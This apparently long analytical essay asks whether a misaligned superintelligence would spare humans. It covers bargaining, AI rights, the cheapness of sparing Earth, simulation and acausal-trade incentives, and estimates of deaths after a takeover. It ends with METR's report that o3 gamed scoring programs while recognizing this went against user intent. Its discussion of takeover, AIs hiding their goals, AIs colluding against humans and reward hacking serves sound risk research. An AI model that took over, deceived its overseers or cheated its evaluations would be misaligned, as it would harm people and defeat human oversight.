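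Giving AIs a right not to be deleted could prevent conflict, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose the right transfers 1,500 units to the AI when it obeys and humans exploit it, leaving the AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than ignore it for 3,000. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to transfer more than 1,000 to make the AI obey, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. The right is also hard to promise credibly, because humans lose whatever the AI gains and would be tempted to take it back.

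Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In a sale, the buyer and seller might each get 3 if both keep their word. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0, so neither risks a deal and both get 1. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, cheating gets each side only 2, and both do better by keeping the deal. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals.

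Humans and AIs couldn't just sign a contract not to attack each other, since the winner of an all-out war would leave no court to enforce it. But small contracts can make peace more valuable. As a rough estimate, if each deal they expect to make adds 3 units to the 3,000 that each side gets from peace, 667 deals would make peace worth 5,001 to each side, which is more than a successful surprise attack.

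This doesn't remove the danger completely. If you expect the other side to attack, attacking is still better than doing nothing, because it gets you 1,000 rather than 0. With 700 expected deals, peace is worth 5,100, and keeping it is better only if you think the chance of an attack is below about 9%. With 2,000 deals, peace is worth 9,000, and you can tolerate almost an 80% chance. So trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of mutual reassurance, which Fearon thinks rational states could usually solve by talking.

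Barnett (2024) makes a related argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An AI that expects its owners to shut it down if they discover its real goals has a reason to pretend it shares theirs. If the law protected it, it could say openly what it wanted and offer something in return. This would make a misaligned AI easier to recognize, which could be valuable even if no large bargain followed.

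But these proposals could make some of the problems worse. Owning property lets an AI accumulate computing power, money and influence, which may bring about the shift in power that makes earlier promises hard to trust. The companies that own AIs would also probably oppose the change, because they would lose their exclusive claim to what those AIs produce, while the benefits of peace are spread over everyone.

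The proposal has a more basic limitation as an argument about superintelligence, because Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with AIs of moderate power, which could do great damage but would risk a lot by attacking. They accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them, although they think comparative advantage could delay this for a long time. Greater power makes a successful attack more likely and may eventually make each deal with humans less valuable to the AI. So more intelligence doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for peace, and beyond some point probably weakens it.

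### AIs that cooperate without humans

Even if humans couldn't enforce their own property rights, AIs might do it for them. AIs that trade with each other would need rules about who owns what, and an AI that ignored those rules when dealing with humans might get a reputation as a thief. Barnett expects future legal systems to grow out of present ones, with AIs as the enforcers. He thinks many AIs would hesitate to take one group's wealth because this would set a precedent that others could later use against them.

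In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that he will steal from you. Humans have well-developed property law, but it never protected the dodo, and until fairly recently it often didn't protect people of other cultures either.

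They also think AIs may be able to make promises to each other in ways that humans can't. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are honest. They might also build a third AI together to represent both their interests. The AIs could invite humans to help design it, but the humans probably couldn't tell a fair design from one that would cheat them. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* likewise suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. If so, AIs could solve the trust problem that Fearon describes among themselves, but humans would still face it.

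This reply is a serious problem for Thompson's second case, in which people are protected because they can move to a rival AI. The AIs could agree not to compete for people, which Thompson says would leave humans trapped. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know whether there will be several AIs. They think a single AI might take control before any rivals catch up, though they say the question is hard to settle.

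One argument that human property rights won't last is based on an imagined city where the law gives mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to do what they choose. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but it is safe to predict that the humans would soon have nearly all the real power.

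The comparison with mice leaves out that people can read contracts, hire lawyers and notice broken promises, and already have detailed agreements with each other about almost everything of value. If AIs did business through the same banks, courts and company registers, separating human property from the rest could be expensive and disruptive. But this is a one-time cost, like *K* in the extension of Thompson's model, and AIs would benefit from the seized property in every later period.

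Barnett has another reason to doubt that AIs would unite against humans. He expects AIs to vary widely, with many no smarter than a person, because running a smarter AI than a job requires wastes computing power. There would then be no obvious line between capable AIs and helpless humans. Weaker AIs would have a reason to defend the existing rules, because they might be next if the most powerful AIs took property from everyone who couldn't defend it. But the weaker AIs would have much less reason to object, and humans would have less protection, if the powerful ones could prove that they would take only what humans own.

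## Would it spare humans because sparing them costs so little?

An AI able to take everything humans have might still let us keep it, because Earth is a tiny part of what a superintelligence could reach. People who say this can mean at least four things: harming us might not be worth the trouble, space might hold enough resources for everyone, we might be useful or interesting to keep around, or the AI might care about us slightly, which might be enough for it to spare us.

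It's easy to switch from one of these claims to another when the first is challenged. When Yudkowsky argued on Twitter that superintelligences won't spare us merely because the solar system is large, people replied that AIs will love us like parents. He expects that if he had argued against that claim instead, someone would have replied that the solar system is large.

### Whether killing us is worth the trouble

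In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, the economist Joshua Gans asks why a superintelligence would bother to kill everyone. He argues that it wouldn't be easy, and that we would be more of a threat to an AI that attacked us than to one that didn't. He says mosquitoes still exist because people know what it would take to wipe out a lesser species. He adds that there are far more resources off Earth than on it, which a patient AI could get, and that an AI might not know yet what it will need from Earth, so it has a reason not to wreck anything it can't replace.

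The point about keeping options open is good, at least while the AI still has much to learn about Earth. The mosquito example is less reassuring, because mosquitoes survive partly for lack of an easy way to kill them all, and an AI that can build an industry in space could presumably find easy ways to do many things. Gans also expects that the AI might use "other control mechanisms" on us, probably without our noticing, so he predicts that we will survive but not that we will stay in charge.

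Gans assumes the AI would have to go out of its way to kill us. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill us as a side effect of using resources. It can take Earth as well as the asteroids. It will collect Earth's energy as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses. And if it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth will freeze even if the AI never touches it.

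Soares recalls from memory that burning a square meter of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as that area receives from the sun in a day. By that figure, burning every living thing on Earth would give the AI about ten days' worth of Earth's sunlight. That is a small amount of energy, but an indifferent AI has no reason to forgo it.

Soares's other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier to kill us than to watch us forever. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. This seems right for an AI that already runs the solar system, but an AI that has only recently seized power may not have guards to spare.

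Some AIs might want so little that they would never get in our way. Yudkowsky imagines one that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel. He says its developer would call it a failure and build another. So even if many possible superintelligences wanted this little, companies would keep building them until one worked hard on difficult problems.

### The size of space

Yudkowsky's calculation addresses the claim that there is room for everyone. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometers. Earth blocks a disc whose radius *R* is about 6,400 kilometers. Its share of the light is therefore

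π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would lose less than a billionth of the sun's energy. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had when Yudkowsky wrote is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is that rich.

Commenters objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. They also pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, a smaller request than asking for a gift. One commenter thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

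Arnault probably would spend the $77, but only because he cares at least a little about such things. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on something "if he wanted to", and that the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. If he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are many more possible purchases than that, so any particular one would be very unlikely to be among them.

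This refutes the claim that an AI with no concern for us would leave us alone because space is big. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about us, space wouldn't need to be big. The sunlight reaching Earth carries more than 200,000 times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use. But an AI could care about us so little that it would spare us only if doing so took almost none of its resources. For an AI like that, the size of space could decide whether we live.

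### Whether we are interesting enough to keep

Elon Musk thinks an AI could have a reason to keep us because we are interesting. In April 2023 he announced plans for a "maximum truth-seeking AI" (Associated Press, 2023). That July, while presenting his new company xAI, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023).

He gave a fuller version in 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because Earth is much more interesting than Mars, which is mostly rocks. Eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical to ones the AI already had, and the AI would lose everything it could have learned from watching us.

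Unlike many optimists, Musk specifies what would motivate the AI to keep us, which is the goal of understanding the universe. Developers would have to give it that goal, and Musk grants that his company's AI, Grok, may not end up with it. He says these things "are only probabilities".

Dwarkesh Patel, one of the interviewers, objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn us into. Musk answered that many copies of one robot would be dull, and that the AI should want variety as well as numbers. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot.

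An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison with rocks isn't enough. Suppose the AI would learn 100 units from leaving Earth alone, 1 unit from covering it with identical robots, and 5,000 units from using it to run thousands of artificial civilizations designed as experiments. Musk compares only the first two options, which makes us look safe, but a curious AI would choose the third.

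Even if the AI did find us more interesting than anything it could make, it might learn most of what it wanted from a few thousand people, and it might learn faster by experimenting on them. Biologists are very interested in mice, and they experiment on them. Fortune brought up a 1967 short story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

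Musk also thinks truth-seeking makes an AI safer. An AI that designs rockets has to get the physics right or the rockets will blow up. He also worries that training an AI to accept contradictory claims could drive it insane. Patel replied that Soviet and Nazi scientists got their physics right too. Musk said many of them were trapped in systems they didn't believe in. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how being right about physics would make an AI care about people.

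His more recent statements are similar. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers an interview broadcast in October 2026 in which he said humans would struggle to control digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence. He compared us to chimpanzees. He argued that people don't usually go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees, so AIs may have little interest in ruling us, and that a curious AI may prefer to see humans flourish and settle other planets. But chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people have cleared their forests for timber and farmland. Few of those people had anything against chimpanzees, so the example illustrates Soares's point about side effects.

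Musk doesn't claim that any of this makes us safe. In *马斯克最新访谈*, 赵 reports that Musk didn't deny still seeing a 10% to 20% chance of AI ending humanity when the editor of *The Economist* asked him about it in another 2026 interview. He may also be hoping for something other than human survival. On Cheeky Pint he described the goal as spreading consciousness and intelligence as widely as possible, which an AI could do without us. Zvi concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

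### A tiny weight on human survival

Musk's remark about the tiny number of extra robots would apply to any motive for keeping us, since the motive only has to outweigh a tiny gain. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in the comments under Soares's post. He guesses that an AI could add between a billionth and a trillionth to its resources by killing us.

Most of what an AI would give up by sparing humans comes from delay. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, so a month's delay would leave the AI with slightly fewer of them. He thinks the energy it would forgo by leaving the biosphere alone is negligible by comparison.

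The argument comes down to a simple condition. Let *c* be the share of its resources that the AI would lose by sparing humans, and let *w* be the largest share it would be willing to give up to keep them alive. If we score using everything as 1, killing humans is worth 1 and sparing them is worth 1 − *c* + *w*. So the AI spares humans when

*w* > *c*

The table shows what three AIs would do as sparing us gets cheaper.

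| Cost share *c* | *w* = 10⁻⁶ | *w* = 10⁻¹¹ | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Doesn't spare us | Doesn't spare us | Doesn't spare us |
| 10⁻⁹ | Spares us | Doesn't spare us | Doesn't spare us |
| 10⁻¹² | Spares us | Spares us | Doesn't spare us |

If *w* is above zero, however small, the AI will spare us as long as it loses little enough by doing so, but if *w* is exactly zero, any loss is enough to stop it from sparing us. Yudkowsky's calculation is about the right column, and Christiano's argument is about the other two. In those two columns, greater capability can help us, because an AI that can reach more of the universe loses a smaller share of it by leaving us Earth.

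The weight an AI puts on human survival can also be negative. Christiano says that tiny preferences "one way or the other" will matter more than the resources the AI would gain by killing us. An AI that slightly disliked having humans around might kill us even if it gained nothing else, as long as killing us also took few resources.

So the dispute is mainly about whether *w* would be positive. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and sees many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. He doesn't know of any intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

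This is some evidence, but humans are only one example, and we also have other preferences about the creatures we care about. Many people would pay to protect cows from cruelty and still eat beef. The condition holds only if *w* is what remains after the AI has weighed everything it wants to do with us.

### Estimates of how many would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about 50% of the people alive to die, and he thinks there is about a 25% chance that everyone does. He counts changing people against their will as death if they would consider it as bad as dying.

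He agrees with Soares that AIs with no motive to keep us alive would kill us, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But keeping us alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even preserving Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth. Scanning everyone's brain and running the copies on computers might take only a trillionth. So an AI with a very small *w* might boil the oceans and keep us in a shelter, or keep only the copies.

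Greenblatt thinks it is about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep us alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or around 70%. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the motive would be much stronger, so that the AIs would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on keeping us alive, and some AIs might not want to expand quickly. Allowing for these, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people at about 25%, and that it kills everyone at 15%.

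Two other causes add to this. AIs that actively wanted to kill people, or do something equally bad to them, contribute about a 4% chance of extinction. If industrial growth doesn't kill everyone, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Together, the three causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

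These numbers are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance of a takeover killing more than 99% of people, which he later lowered to about 20%. A commenter on his notes accepted the general approach but put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10% to 15%. If we replace the 85% in Greenblatt's first step with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, the chance that a small motive saves us falls from about 70% to 10%.

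### When sparing us gets expensive

Greenblatt's 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough covers several ways that *c* could be much larger than a billionth, along with the possibility that the AI never gets round to such a low priority. For example, *c* would be larger if the AI were impatient. Suppose it values anything it gets next year 1% less than the same thing this year. Delaying all its plans by a month would then reduce their value by about 0.08%, roughly 800,000 times a billionth. An AI with *w* = 10⁻⁶ would spare us if it were perfectly patient, but not if it had even this slight impatience. But Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would usually have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

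Competition between AIs could increase how much an AI gives up by sparing humans. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one waits a month to keep Earth livable, it ends up half as big as its rival and gets a third of everything instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. If both wait, their shares stay equal, and the loss is again less than a billionth. So our survival could depend on whether the AIs can make and keep an agreement to slow down. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly.

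The takeover itself is also dangerous, even if the AI would keep us alive afterwards. Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 90% to 91%. That improvement is worth about 1% of everything the AI hopes to get, so *w* would have to be more than about 0.01 for the AI to spare them. An AI with *w* = 10⁻⁶ would let us live once it had won, but before then it would kill us for a much smaller improvement in its chances.

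Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. A much stronger AI might win so easily that killing us would hardly improve its chances. But a weaker AI could attempt a takeover before a stronger one exists.

### Caring about the wrong thing

Even if *w* is well above *c*, the AI might do something else with the resources it sets aside for us. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on their book's website. They doubt AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data, but they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI acquires a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it.

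Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate, without predicting, some of the many ways an AI could care a little. It might grant any wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all life forms equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because there are so many of them.

They also expect the AI's preferences to interfere with each other. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them a little first. Suppose it scores each living human at 1, and each human it has edited to be easier to manage at 1.01. It would give up resources to have people on Earth, but it would prefer the edited ones. The condition *w* > *c* compares sparing us only with killing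 us, so it leaves out the option of editing us.

In his exchange with Christiano, Soares said he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an optimized imitation of us, which he counts as killing us. So he and Christiano disagree less about whether *w* would be zero than about what it would apply to. This explains why Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

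Another commenter under his post suggested a kind of concern that would be harder to misdirect. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of whoever already exists, whether humans or a civilization of octopus people, without particularly wanting humans to exist. This seems more promising than a wish to make us happy, because the AI wouldn't have to work out what is good for us. If it wasn't sure whether an action would violate someone's boundaries, it could ask. However, humans have also often mistreated weaker groups and other species, and it isn't obvious which lesson an AI would learn from our culture.

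An AI that spared us might not give us anything else. The commenter who was skeptical of Greenblatt's 85% described an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every human it kills, gains 1,000 units from a star it uses itself, and gains 10 from a star it gives to humans. It would lose as much value by killing all 8 billion of us as by losing 8 million stars, so it would go to a lot of trouble to keep us alive, but it would never give us a star.

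## Would it behave well in case it is being watched or could be repaid?

An AI that didn't care whether humans survived might still spare us if it thought someone else would reward it for doing so. It couldn't be certain that the world it had conquered was real, or that it would never meet anyone stronger. Keeping us alive would use so little of what it had that even a small chance of a reward might make it worthwhile, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

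The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed a version of it on the SL4 message board. The reward could come from people running a simulation, from aliens the AI meets later, or from a civilization it can never contact. Each case requires something different of the AI.

### Simulators who test AIs

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a detailed plan. Suppose humans somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their values, then settle much of the universe. They could simulate many civilizations on the verge of building advanced AI. Whenever a misaligned AI took over a simulated world, they would watch what it did.

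To pass the test, the AI has to prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them. It can still take the rest of the universe. If it passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. The best it can expect after failing is a server to run on.

An AI that has just taken over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these tests. Suppose it wants paperclips. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is a test. If *p* is the chance of a test, it does better by sparing us when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The humans could raise *p* by running more simulations. They could also offer more than ten planets, and they might have to if sparing Earth would delay the AI's expansion into space, because the philosopher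 Toby Ord calculates that each year's delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach.

*Message to Any Future AI* adds that there may be simulations inside simulations, so an AI that got out of one test might still be in another. The text is meant for an AI to read. Matolcsi likewise hopes a future AI will find his post and take it as evidence that some humans really want to make these payments.

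For this plan to work, the AI has to weigh the likely consequences of its actions, take the simulation hypothesis seriously, and want something the simulators can give it. It doesn't need an unusual decision theory (a rule for choosing between actions). Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes possible AIs that optimize only for the return on a single action, and a promise of planets later wouldn't tempt them. An AI that mainly wants to survive should be easier to persuade, since it hardly needs Earth and wouldn't want to risk the simulators switching it off. An AI might also want something so cruel that no decent simulator would provide it.

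Soares had earlier criticized plans that punish simulated AIs for disobeying. He expects a superintelligence to ignore such threats, because giving in would encourage others to make more of them. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by offering a reward and treating even uncooperative AIs reasonably well.

### Aliens it meets later

An AI spreading through space might eventually meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or who would refuse to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. This reason to spare humans also holds under an ordinary decision theory. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, so the AI would have to be patient. It would also have to expect the aliens to care what happened to us.

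Even an AI that hoped to be repaid might not need to leave us alone. Soares suggests that it could scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case a buyer appeared. Friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the people in them somewhere to live. That would be better than nothing, but it would depend on the aliens' kindness, and other buyers might want the scans for something else.

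### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is a bargain between agents who can't communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Suppose AIs take over in 99 out of 100 worlds, and humans stay in control in the other one. If the humans predict that the AIs would spare people in exchange for paperclips, the humans make the paperclips in the world they control.

If each AI gives up one planet, the 99 AIs together lose 99 planets' worth of paperclips. The bargain therefore increases the total only if the humans make more than 99 planets' worth, which would be a lot to give for a rescue they could never see.

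An AI that considers only what its actions cause would refuse, since nothing it does can affect another world. To accept, it would need a decision theory that accounts for the link between its choice and other agents' predictions of that choice, and it would have to care about paperclips it will never see.

Soares thinks people often mistake decision theories of this kind for a friendly disposition. In the essay Matolcsi was answering, Soares imagines an AI with such a decision theory playing a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The AI cheats the rock, because the rock would do the same thing whatever the AI did. Similarly, if people can't tell whether an AI would repay them for switching it on, their decision doesn't depend on whether it would, so the AI has no reason to. Humans with a superintelligence of their own might do better, because they could predict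 the AI accurately.

Simulations could also help with AIs that see no point in acausal trade. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lists them for this purpose, because such AIs might still behave well in case they were being simulated. The number of simulations matters to these AIs. But an AI that simply adds up paperclips across all worlds wouldn't care whether humans ran a hundred tests that each gave it one planet or one test that gave it a hundred.

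*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes acausal trade from evidential cooperation in large worlds, which involves no exchange. In the latter, an agent cooperates because it expects agents who reason like it to make the same choice elsewhere. The more alike they are, the stronger the reason to cooperate. That may not help us much if the agents most like a misaligned AI are other misaligned AIs.

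### The price of insurance

Suppose an AI expects to control a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare humans. That is a billionth of its resources, which by Yudkowsky's figure is roughly twice the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth. Suppose it also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is in a test whose organizers would reward it with 10,000 galaxies for sparing us. The expected reward is 10 galaxies and the expected loss is just under 1, so sparing us gains it about 9 galaxies on average.

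This result holds for any goal that more galaxies would help the AI achieve, such as making paperclips, computing digits of pi or building monuments to itself.

But the AI also has to consider simulators who want the opposite. Some might give 10,000 galaxies to an AI that pursued its own projects and let humans die.

| Chance of a reward for sparing humans | Chance of a reward for letting them die | Average gain from sparing them |
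|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 9 galaxies |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 4 galaxies |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −1 galaxy |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | −11 galaxies |

If an AI is as likely to be rewarded for sparing us as for not sparing us, and the rewards are equally large, they cancel out and leave only what it would give up by sparing us. So the AI needs a reason to think that a reward for sparing us is more likely or would be larger. Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should believe in God in case he exists, has the same problem if there could be a god who rewards disbelief.

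Soares asks why simulators wouldn't reward an AI for being good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the AI would ask who is likely to simulate Earth at this moment, and that descendants of a civilization like ours are an obvious answer. Those descendants might be humans or misaligned AIs, but he thinks the humans would have at least as good a reason as the AIs to run such a simulation.

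A commenter objected that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill them with young AIs like its former self and reward the ones that ignored humans, so that real young AIs would feel free to do the same. If AIs win far more often than humans do, they will also have far more resources for this. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up several to gain one, so he expects humans to offer larger rewards.

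This seems like a reasonable answer for AIs that just want more of something. People have an obvious motive to pay for human survival, and it is harder to see why many simulators would pay for our deaths. But Greenblatt mentions that someone might pay an AI to harm humans to threaten others who care about them, although he thinks it unlikely that AIs would be actively motivated to kill us.

Insurance would also do little to protect us during the takeover, because even a slightly better chance of winning would then be worth far more to the AI than an expected reward of 10 galaxies. Matolcsi accepts this and doesn't think his plan makes it safe to build a misaligned AI.

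### Who would pay for us

Soares's main objection in the discussion under Matolcsi's post is that there may be almost no humans to repay the AI. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches. A 20% chance that humanity builds AI safely could mean that a fifth of the branches from here will succeed. It could also mean a 20% chance that the problem is easy enough for nearly every branch to solve, and an 80% chance that it is too hard for nearly all of them. In the second case, if our branch fails, there will be almost no survivors in similar branches to repay the AI on our behalf.

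Soares suspects that the outcome is settled in roughly this way. He calculates that if success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, the survivors would be so rare that all the matter they owned couldn't buy a single star for the humans who lost. (He means this as a threshold, not an estimate.)

Matolcsi replies that the payers only have to come from a civilization *similar* to ours, which could have branched off 200 years ago. Another participant pointed out that chance events decide who is born. If one researcher's existence lowers the risk from AI by even one in 10 billion, a little luck a few decades ago could have changed the odds by vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago. But survivors from such a distant branch would mostly be strangers to us, and they would have a huge number of other doomed civilizations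 to choose from.

Humans might also prefer to use the resources for themselves. A utilitarian would rather fill ten planets with happy people than give them to a paperclip maker in return for sparing one. Matolcsi wants to promise now to repay the AI, because he worries that he will care less once he and his friends are safe. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought the child might well keep the promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his wealth. Another commenter argued that a young AI won't know whether humans will keep their word either, so it will put the chance at 50% and still take the deal. In the example with galaxies, halving the chance of a reward still leaves an average gain of about 4.

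Estimates of how likely anyone is to repay an AI for sparing us vary widely. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that acausal trade with humans in other branches would make an AI spare us at about 1%, and gave 5% to 10% for trade with aliens of either kind, reasoning that the aliens would have to be sad about losing humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

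After a private exchange with Matolcsi, Soares later conceded that simulators could make offers that a misaligned AI should take, even without knowing exactly which AIs exist elsewhere. But he thinks the simulation is unnecessary. Aliens who would hide and then pay the AI two stars for giving one to its makers could instead openly buy the makers from the AI for one star and give them the other. The question is then whether anyone nearby wants to buy us and what they would do with us, and Soares expects the answer to be strange rather than nice.

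### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers whether a superintelligence might have to answer to a community of powerful beings. The "cosmic host" is his term for the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, who could include simulators, alien civilizations, other superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because there are so many ways for one to exist. Its members might share norms and enforce them through direct contact or by predicting each other's choices.

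Bostrom expects superintelligences to understand the reasons for following such norms better than we do. He expects an AI to comply if doing so serves its own goals, but if the reasons are moral, it may need moral motives as well as understanding.

But Bostrom is mainly asking what kind of superintelligence people should build, and he doesn't claim that the norms would protect humans from a misaligned one. The host might care more about whether a new AI cooperates with its neighbors than about what happened to its makers. He even describes a case in which the host would prefer alignment to fail. If failures usually produced AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consisted of AIs with that goal, they might welcome another one.

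*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether advanced civilizations would try to influence strangers. Some might hide for fear of attack. Others might shut down most of their activity for billions of years, guarding only their own resources until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. An AI can't expect a reward from a civilization that takes no interest in how it behaves.

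Bostrom also notes that some prudential reasons to behave well depend on uncertainty that may not last. This is a problem for an argument about a sufficiently intelligent AI, because greater intelligence might let it find out whether anyone is watching. Soares thinks it could, since the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. Matolcsi replies that the AI can't know how much computing power its simulators have, or even whether their world has the same physics. Still, his plan requires that, before the AI becomes smart enough to investigate, it binds itself never to harm humans. If it investigates first and finds that it is in the real world, it will know that no simulators are testing it.

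## Do current models act on what they understand, and do abler ones cooperate more?

The optimistic arguments are about AIs that nobody has built, but we can test some of the arguments' assumptions on current models. If a model knows what its user wants but does something else, understanding doesn't guarantee a motive to act on it, at least at that level of ability. If this happens less often as models become more capable, an optimist has some reason to expect the trend to continue. We couldn't infer from either result how a superintelligence would behave, since it would have options no current model has, and its developers might train it differently.

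Evidence about motives is also harder to collect than evidence about ability. A test of ability only has to find out what a model can do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a test of alignment has to find out whether the model will misbehave when it has the chance. Methods for this are still at an early stage.

### Cheating that the model recognizes as cheating

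METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated to get high scores on programming and AI research tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, had checked with human testers that the instructions were clear. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer computed beforehand. o3's program found that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

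METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. On another set, RE-Bench, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. These figures may be too low, because METR's detection methods missed some cases.

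After o3 produced its plan for the graphics chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so it didn't always cheat knowingly.

METR then tried to make its wishes clearer. It added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR's human testers also had a reason to cheat, because a higher score earned them more money, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar. (They did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few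 used them.)

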